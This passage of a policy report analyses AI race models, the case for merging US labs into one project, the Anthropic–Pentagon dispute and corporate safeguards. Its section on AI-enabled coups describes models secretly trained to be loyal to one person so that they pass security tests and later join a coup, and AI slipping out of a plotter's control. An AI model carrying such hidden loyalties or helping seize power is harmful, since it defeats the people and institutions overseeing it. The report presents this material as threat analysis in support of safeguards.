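The share of the gap in catastrophe risk that is due to the contest depends on which of two causes is removed first, the contest or the labs' failure to count all the hazard they add. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap with the common rule's result. If each lab first had to count all the hazard it adds, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the harm it adds gives three times as much weight to every private gain, including the prize.

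The 18 months and the 75 percent risk are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months and the 6 percent follow from those choices. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest's share of the gap falls to 44 percent on average (69 percent if it goes first and 20 percent if it goes second).

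No value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed research share if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the general risk. The model also requires safety knowledge to grow with time. If it doesn't, delay only adds exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

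The finding that more labs raise total risk is somewhat more robust. In the main calculation, adding a lab does not by itself increase the hazard if every lab keeps the same research share. When Gan instead gives each lab its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down in response to new rivals, but total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five.

Setting N to 1 reduces the racing lab's requirement to r, so a single lab would choose the same slow pace as three labs under a common rule. This is the best formal argument for a merger, but it supports the rule equally well, and the rule would leave the labs separate.

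Voluntary restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less. If one of three labs slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful, since rivals in their model should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small change depends on the size of the prize, and they speed up if the prize is small.

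Devoting computing power to safety also has a limited effect on its own. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the risk under racing would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the labs would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. Under a common rule, the same share would cut the risk to about 4 percent. Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, to slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

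Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign developers and criminals can also read what they release. Publication might therefore slow the race at home while increasing the number of people who hold dangerous models.

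### When competitors can slow down together

Gan's labs choose a research share once and keep it, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change their development speed at any time, within a range from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public preparedness, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. The firms face no risk while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either passes it, both face a possible disaster that would end their profits forever.

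The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with the threshold. Starting from the threshold, they do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing the same value as it has under the actual risk. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate set by α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a rate set by β. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced, but by only 10 percent if both kept pace with safety, which advances half as fast. Racing together then adds 10 percentage points of growth a year, so the firms prefer to pace together once the effective hazard reaches 10 percent a year. These figures are invented, and even when the firms prefer pacing together, one might still gain by breaking away.

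Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the hazard is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing works because a firm that falls behind races to catch up, which limits what its rival can gain from breaking away. The leading firm goes only a certain distance past the threshold, then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up.

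Faster safety progress and greater patience make pacing easier, while secrecy makes it harder. If a firm can develop a model internally and reveal it only after a delay, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is consistent with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information is dangerous, because the teams in that paper choose their precautions only once. Information about a rival can only help them decide how much to cut those precautions, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond to the rival.

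This suggests that a government could do a lot by making the internal progress of already competing companies visible, and might not need to merge them. But the model has only two firms, they agree about the size of the risk, and safety research advances however little they spend on it. Firms that wrongly believe the risk is low would race.

### A merger at home and a race abroad

A single American project would end the race between American companies but not the one with China. Gan's formula describes companies in one country, but it can give a rough estimate of the effect. If two national projects replaced three labs, the requirement for a month's delay would fall from 8.3 to 5.0 percent, the same as for two racing labs. But states that expect military dominance may care more about a head start than companies do, which would raise κ. If κ were about 1.7 times as high, two states would be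 as unwilling to slow down as three companies.

Another reason for caution is that a merger could increase enmity between the remaining teams. Having fewer teams lowers the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but the American and Chinese governments probably fear each other's victory more than OpenAI fears Google's.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument the belief behind Aschenbrenner's project, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that the same belief makes a race too dangerous to enter. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centers before the project finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

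The United States could race without a serious risk of war under one of three conditions, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- **Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do.** Then they are not racing to build it, and the United States has no reason to hurry.
- **It hides its progress.** A project of this size would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that China would probably notice.
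- **China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning.** Then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Security creates a related dilemma. China could keep up cheaply by stealing the project's work, but preventing theft would give China more reason to use force. Gathering the work in one place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman add that the kind of progress needed for a decisive advantage is also the kind most likely to lead to loss of control. AI would have to improve so fast that other countries could not catch up or intervene, which would leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the project succeeded, whoever ran it might be able to overpower democratic institutions at home.

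This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner because it starts from his premise. It is weaker against a state project that aims to prevent misuse and expects no decisive advantage. The premise may also be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fight in a crisis even if that fear were unfounded.

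Whether states can avoid a race depends partly on what kind of game it is. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other to. The middle range of the model by Roussel and colleagues is also a trust dilemma.

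A state in a trust dilemma may still choose to race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American officials think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back, an outcome they consider just as bad. They therefore go ahead, but they would hold back if they could verify that China was doing the same, so Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in inspections. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from the University of Pennsylvania, is more doubtful about traditional arms control and proposes an "AI cartel" to distinguish military uses from civilian ones.

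China's intentions therefore matter a great deal. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If both claims are right, an American crash program meant to win a race with China could cause one.

### Theft and the lead over China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They doubt that merging the projects would reduce domestic racing as much as it first seems. Teams inside a single project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also sometimes rewards safety. Companies may look for flaws in each other's models or publish safety research to appear more responsible, and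 they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

Hadshar and Davidson, like Aschenbrenner, think a larger lead over China could leave the United States room for caution. They think slowing down would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first becomes an existential threat and safety work is most useful. Pooling the companies' chips might speed up American work enough to allow some slowing down during that period.

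But the lead grows only if China does not speed up as well. Suppose pooling chips brings the American project forward by six months, and China responds with a merger that also saves it six months. The lead would be the same, and everyone would have six months less to prepare. Hadshar and Davidson also mention ways a merger could slow the United States down. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan.

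Centralization would have mixed effects on security too. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money than any one company and closer access to government protection. But it would be a more attractive target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. The number of some weak points, such as employees and buildings, depends on total size, so a project larger than all the companies combined could have more of them. The government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

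Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has great resources and would then have an even stronger motive to steal. This supports the proliferation argument for state control more than it supports Aschenbrenner's hope of protecting the American lead.

Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but they warn against confidence either way. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is closer to the 75 percent in Gan's main example could accept more concentrated power in return for a modest reduction in that risk.

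They also list ways they could be wrong. Several companies might be impossible to secure, for instance, or regulation might fail to restrain them. China might lack the chips to speed up much, in which case a merger would increase the American lead. America's large lead in computing power makes this last possibility somewhat more plausible, though China would need far fewer chips if it could steal a finished model.

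Hadshar and Davidson think doing either arrangement well matters more than choosing between one project and several. A single project could do only the initial large-scale training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could continue, but need a central body's approval before training much more capable models. This second design is close to Gan's common rule and would leave the companies' owners in place.

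### Would a state project spend its lead on safety?

In the models, a developer goes more slowly if it gains less from being first or bears more of the harm its haste may cause. Much of the case for a single project rests on the assumption that a government would behave like such a developer.

The single lab in Gan's model slows down because it understands the risk, wants to survive to collect its payoff and is patient, with a discount rate of only 3 percent a year. A president who wanted results before an election might be far less patient. At a discount rate of 2 percent a month, the requirement for a month's delay would be eight times that of the common rule, but still only about a quarter of the requirement for three racing labs. Impatience alone would not cancel the benefit of a merger, although competition from a foreign rival could.

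Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry", meaning a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed, can improve welfare in some circumstances. Such a project can also encourage private competitors to be more careful. The model shows what the project could achieve once it exists, but gives no reason to expect Congress or the president to create one.

A single project might not use its lead to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if beating China is part of the reason for a merger, pausing may become politically harder, even with a bigger lead. The advisory commission that recommended an American AGI program in 2024 wanted the program to race. The Atomic Energy Commission put bombs first even though it had a legal monopoly at home.

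On the other hand, a state project would be free of commercial pressure, and a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could stop all American frontier work with one decision. Competing companies would need a common rule, or enough trust in one another to slow down voluntarily.

One kind of evidence that would help settle the matter is how the project divides its computing power. If the share for safety research grew as the American lead grew, the project would be using its lead to improve safety rather than just to train larger models. If today's companies published comparable figures, researchers could check whether a developer devotes a larger share of its computing power to safety when it is further ahead.

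China's response matters just as much. If Beijing merged its laboratories or moved chips into a crash program after an American step toward centralization, that would support Hadshar and Davidson's fear, especially if earlier Chinese plans showed no such intention. War games offer weaker evidence because the players don't face the consequences of a real war. In one that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. To compare security, trained intruders could test whether one site is harder to steal from than several companies guarded to the same standard.

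Most of this evidence would arrive only after a merger, when the merger would be hard to reverse. A government could learn something sooner by setting a common speed limit on AI development for the existing companies and seeing whether it kept to that limit under pressure. If it dropped the limit as soon as a Chinese model caught up, it would probably not pause its own project in the same situation.

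## Who could restrain a government or a company that controls powerful AI

A speed limit or a safety board restrains a developer only if somebody can make the developer's leaders obey. Supporters of state control rely on the constitution for this, and supporters of private control rely on courts and competition. Both also rely on an older restraint, which is that leaders need many people to carry out their orders and those people can refuse.

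### Rulers who need fewer people

Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Anyone plotting against a constitution has to recruit some of these people, and each person approached may refuse or expose the plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI more capable than people could remove this restraint, even in established democracies.

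Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6 percent (0.95¹⁰⁰). If AI does most of the officers' work and only five people need to know, that chance rises to about 77 percent (0.95⁵). The 5 percent is invented, and real officers watch each other, so one refusal may start many more. But a plot that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret under almost any assumption.

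Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power. The leaders of an army or a ministry could staff it with AI systems that obey only them. Someone who trains a model could make it secretly loyal to one person, so that military robots using it might pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until the group was strong enough to take over.

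Davidson described three routes to power in an interview, Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025). In a military coup, plotters turn the existing armed forces against the government. A private group could instead build its own AI-controlled forces. The third route, which Davidson calls autocratization, is for an elected leader to use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

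A head of state is well placed for a military coup or autocratization. He or she already commands the army, and may be able to use AI to replace officers and officials who might resist, one department at a time, without openly breaking a law. The head of an AI company has no army, but the company trains the models that an army may later use and learns what they can do before anyone else. Models secretly trained to be loyal to the company head could let that person take control of forces the government believes are its own, and this would be easier to hide than building a private army.

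Aschenbrenner's case for trusting the American state relies partly on officers who refuse illegal orders. A government could remove that restraint by replacing those officers with AI, which weakens his case. He himself points out that company heads would be no easier to restrain.

The coup argument is based on the assumptions that AI will surpass the best human experts in the fields needed to seize power and that it will obey whoever controls it. If it does not obey reliably, a plotter who gives AI control of an army could lose power to the AI. The plot would still endanger everyone else, because the plotter would have removed the people who might have stopped the AI.

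Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other bodies. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A model that refuses to help with a coup could help stop it, as an officer who refuses can. But somebody has to decide what the model should refuse, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over a version of that question.

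### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage rules and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the rules but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

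Anthropic's chief executive explained his objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a full picture of the life of every person in the country. His objection to autonomous weapons was more practical. He thought they might prove critical to national defense but that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability.

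Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are also the two uses that matter most to the coup argument. Surveillance would help a ruler find opponents, and autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on them. Amodei wrote that such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops show every day.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account in the court's order, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied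 that the threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received a formal letter on March 4. Under Secretary Emil Michael had just written the memo calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat," but that morning he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close here."

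### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater." After the memo leaked, Amodei (2026) apologized in *Where things stand with the Department of War* for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

OpenAI published its national security principles in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two prohibitions cover the uses Anthropic refused.

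The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms but punished Anthropic for similar ones. One possible explanation is that OpenAI leaves more of the interpretation to the government. OpenAI's principles say that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone." Hegseth had also ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use. If OpenAI's contract includes that clause, its bans may add little to what the law already prohibits. Another explanation is that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing them, as a federal judge later found.

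### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on March 9. One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in late March while the case before her continued, and ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor on August 27.

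Lin's order describes how little evidence the government had for calling Anthropic a risk. Its whole case was in a four-page memo. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. The government eventually conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, and relied on its distrust of Anthropic. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech and denied it a chance to respond before penalizing it. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

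The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, defines risk more broadly. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the definition covers "any person," hostile or not, who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology an agency relies on. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under this law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a war.

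On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized by contract. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions," but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

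Both rulings can stand because the laws differ, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the judges also looked at different technical risks. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use, while Katsas considered what Anthropic might train a model to refuse. PJ Media reports that Claude had refused some official requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and would probably notice common refusals, but a rare one might first appear during an operation.

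On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20.

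By then the Pentagon had largely got what it wanted. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's fast-tracked switch to other models. Hegseth had originally announced that contractors could do no business with Anthropic, but under the September ruling the Pentagon could bar Claude only from work done for the department. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes his examples of forbidden uses, battlefield management and weapons development, which go well beyond the two bans in the court record.

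Anthropic's warnings about AI have also been used against it. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse a rehearing and cited the company's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses to the world. Someone who believes those statements can conclude that Anthropic should have either more or less say over how people use its models.

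### A supplier's veto and a citizen's protection

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The insult rests on a serious democratic argument. Voters choose the president, Congress pays for the armed forces, and courts can stop an illegal order, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier may forbid a lawful use because its executives think the law is outdated, those executives are making a decision that belongs to Congress, and the next supplier's executives might have worse values.

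The argument would be strongest if Anthropic had demanded a say in particular operations. Michael claimed that it had. In a court declaration, he said that at a December 2025 meeting the company's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage rules. Amodei denied wanting such a role and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

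A supplier that offers to leave has a veto only if nobody else can do the work, and the Pentagon was able to buy something similar elsewhere. Anthropic's models may have been nearly irreplaceable for a time, since the Pentagon used them in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The veto objection would be much more serious if a merger or a large technical lead left the country with only one developer.

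Supporters of Anthropic's refusal say it protected citizens where the law did not. Members of both parties in Congress had objected to warrantless purchases of personal data, but the purchases were still legal in February 2026, so only a ban that covered lawful uses could have helped. The protection was weak, however, because Anthropic enforced its bans on the Pentagon only by contract and could not see whether the Pentagon followed them. After Anthropic lost the contract, its bans did not protect anyone from surveillance that used another company's model.

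The dispute made the question public, which may be its most lasting benefit. Congress could settle the question by forbidding both uses or by permitting them under conditions. The military would then have to obey a rule made by elected representatives, and no company would need to impose its own. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

The rulings leave a gap in the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose. A model that refuses only illegal orders would in principle be compatible with "all lawful uses", but somebody has to tell the model what is legal, and a leader planning a coup will insist that the orders are legal. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, officials could exclude a supplier whose model refused orders as unconstitutional more often than they liked, if they could show a reasonable fear that it would refuse authorized work.

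### Boards, trustees and shareholders

Anthropic's refusal depended on its leaders' willingness to lose business, and its corporate structure is supposed to protect that willingness. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets them put safety before profit but does not clearly require it in a particular case.

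The structure faced a new test when Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, so new investors cannot outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees who can elect and remove a majority of the directors, holds another special share. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves and would have to act through the directors they choose.

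These arrangements do more to protect the founders from impatient shareholders than to restrain the founders on the public's behalf. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests. Since the founders must be unanimous, any one of them could still block the trust's dissolution.

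Money makes such an alliance more likely. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after Anthropic's listing, and the company's 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion in equity. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) put the company's value at $2.01 trillion when trading began. If announcing a delay cut that value by 5 percent, shareholders would lose about $100 billion. Anthropic was also unprofitable and needed cash for more computing power, so a low share price could limit what it built next.

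Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks," and that its safeguards might prove inadequate. Shareholders who bought after reading these warnings will find it harder to complain about a delay, but the warnings do not oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

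Anthropic weakened its most important safety commitment before it had any public shareholders. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, the month of the Pentagon's ultimatum. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

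There is a reasonable argument for the change. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk far less than a common rule would and gives up much of its chance to win. But a promise that applies only to a company with a big lead doesn't help in a close race, when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest. The company already had its trust and public-benefit status, and neither stopped it from changing the promise.

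In the same month, Anthropic's leaders held to two limits against the Pentagon and dropped a limit on themselves. According to the Clearinghouse, the company later gave the court evidence that the first decision might lose it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. This suggests that its leaders would give up a large customer on principle, but were less willing to let a competitor get ahead. Outsiders who want a developer to slow down should probably not rely on its board to make it do so.

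### Which checks survive secrecy and a merger

Courts can restrain either a government or a company, but they need a plaintiff and evidence. Anthropic was independent of the government and had the money and motive to sue, but it saw some of the documents behind the designation only after it sued. A citizen under secret surveillance may never learn that they have a reason to sue. Private developers are usually easier to sue than the state, which can ask judges to defer to it on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in April.

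Elections are a reason to prefer state control, because voters can remove a president but have no say over founders who hold 50.1 percent of a company's votes. However, a president who was using AI to dismantle other checks might also try to control the next election. Congress can bind both presidents and companies by law and can refuse to fund a government project, but it can do little if officials keep it poorly informed. In his letters notifying congressional committees of the designation, Hegseth did not say what milder measures he had considered, though the law allowed the designation only if none were reasonably available.

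Competitors limited Anthropic's power over the Pentagon, which also limited the good its refusal could do. They protect more reliably against secret loyalties. When an army buys AI from several independent developers, it is harder for any one of them to capture the army, and each has the skill to check the others' models for faults.

Employees can also act as a check. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, a competitor. Employees with large shareholdings in a listed company may be less willing to publicly oppose their own employer. Government staff have less to gain from a rising share price, but they can go to prison for disclosing secrets. AI that replaces employees would weaken this check on both companies and governments.

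The public first learned of the dispute from the press, and officials resented the coverage. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for calling the company a threat. Lin's ruling protects a company that criticizes the government in public, but the Pentagon kept its ban under the other law.

Secrecy and a merger would affect these checks differently:

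| Check | If the work is secret | If company and state merge |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Weak, because few people know enough to sue | Weaker, because the developer can no longer sue the government |
| Elections | Weak, because voters cannot judge what they cannot see | Survive, and extend to the developer |
| Congress | Survives if some members receive full briefings | Survives, with more power over the budget |
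| Competitors | Survive, but know less about each other | Only foreign ones remain |
| Employees | Can refuse, but cannot safely speak out | Can refuse until AI replaces them, but have one employer |
| Press | Depends on leaks | Survives, but faces more secrecy laws |

A merger without secrecy would have some merit, because it would give voters and Congress authority over people who now answer mainly to themselves. But a project like Aschenbrenner's would be secret, so voters would know very little about it. Supervision would then fall mostly to a few members of Congress with access to the secrets, who might belong to the president's party.

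Congress could preserve some of the other checks by writing them into the law that created the project. It could require outside developers to test the project's models for secret loyalties, give inspectors a right to sue, and protect staff who report illegal orders to congressional committees. It would have to act before the merger, while the companies were still independent enough to lobby for such terms and the government still needed their cooperation.

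## Why a believed warning may not change who builds

Congress is unlikely to write safeguards for a state AI project, or to reorganize the industry at all, unless something alarms it. Even a believable warning of catastrophe might not be enough. In 2026, people who followed the industry disagreed about what such warnings achieve. Some thought they would lead the state to step in, some thought they mainly helped companies raise money, and others thought they did not change who was building AI.

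### Three views of what warnings do

Alex Karp runs Palantir, a software company that works for the US military. At an investors' summit in March 2026, he predicted that Silicon Valley would bring nationalization on itself if it boasted of taking everyone's white-collar jobs while turning the military away. Elon Musk replied "Good point," according to Futurism. Karp was describing a reaction to lost jobs and refusals to serve the state, and he did not say that warnings of catastrophe would have the same effect.

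David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report from June 2026. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Karp and Sacks both expect alarm to increase the state's role. However, a license that keeps out new competitors would make the existing companies more valuable, whereas nationalization would take them from their shareholders.

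Others regard the warnings as advertising. In January 2026, Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the timing was no coincidence, because investors want to own part of the most consequential technology in history. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, told AFP that the companies' talk of a possible slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash.

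The timing is weak evidence, because companies that raise money this often will publish many of their warnings shortly before or after a funding round. In 2023, about three years before it filed to sell shares, OpenAI began calling for an international body with power to limit AI's growth. A warning can also be true even if it helps a company raise money.

The New Republic also gives the case for the third view, that warnings don't change who builds frontier AI. The argument is that if a company stopped building, its employees would leave for competitors, its valuation would collapse, its investors would sue, and China would carry on. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies kept building AI.

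These views are compatible, since officials, investors and developers can react differently to the same warning. The developers' reaction is the hardest to explain, because someone who expects a catastrophe would seem to have a strong reason to stop building.

### A hazard that everyone shares

The simplest explanation is that stopping may not prevent the catastrophe. Suppose a developer gains V by building a powerful system, which has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that would cost the developer D. Building is then worth V − pD. If the developer stops, a rival builds the system anyway with probability r. In that case the developer loses L by falling behind and still faces the catastrophe, so stopping is worth −r(L + pD). Building is better than stopping by

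V + rL − (1 − r)pD

The danger, pD, is weighted by 1 − r, the chance that stopping keeps the system from existing. If a rival is certain to take over the work, r is 1 and the danger does not affect the decision.

For illustration, the table sets V and L at 10 and D at 1,000. A positive number means the developer does better by building.

| Chance that a rival builds | Result if p = 0.1 | Result if p = 0.3 | Stopping is better if p is above |
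|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −90 | −290 | 1% |
| 50% | −35 | −135 | 3% |
| 90% | +9 | −11 | 19% |
| 99% | +18.9 | +16.9 | No value is high enough |
| 100% | +20 | +20 | No value is high enough |

A warning that raises the developer's estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.3 persuades it to stop if the chance of replacement is 90 percent, but not if the chance is 100 percent, even though the developer fully believes the warning.

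AI executives often talk as if r were close to 1. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. These statements fit the formula well, but a company with no wish to stop could also make them, because it would not have to stop while nobody can meet the condition.

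Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a fuller model, in which two states race to deploy AGI. Deploying costs c. With probability s the system is safe and the first state to deploy wins a prize worth V. Otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, a state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so once V reaches

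c ÷ s

D again drops out. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only once V exceeds

[c + (1 − s)D] ÷ s

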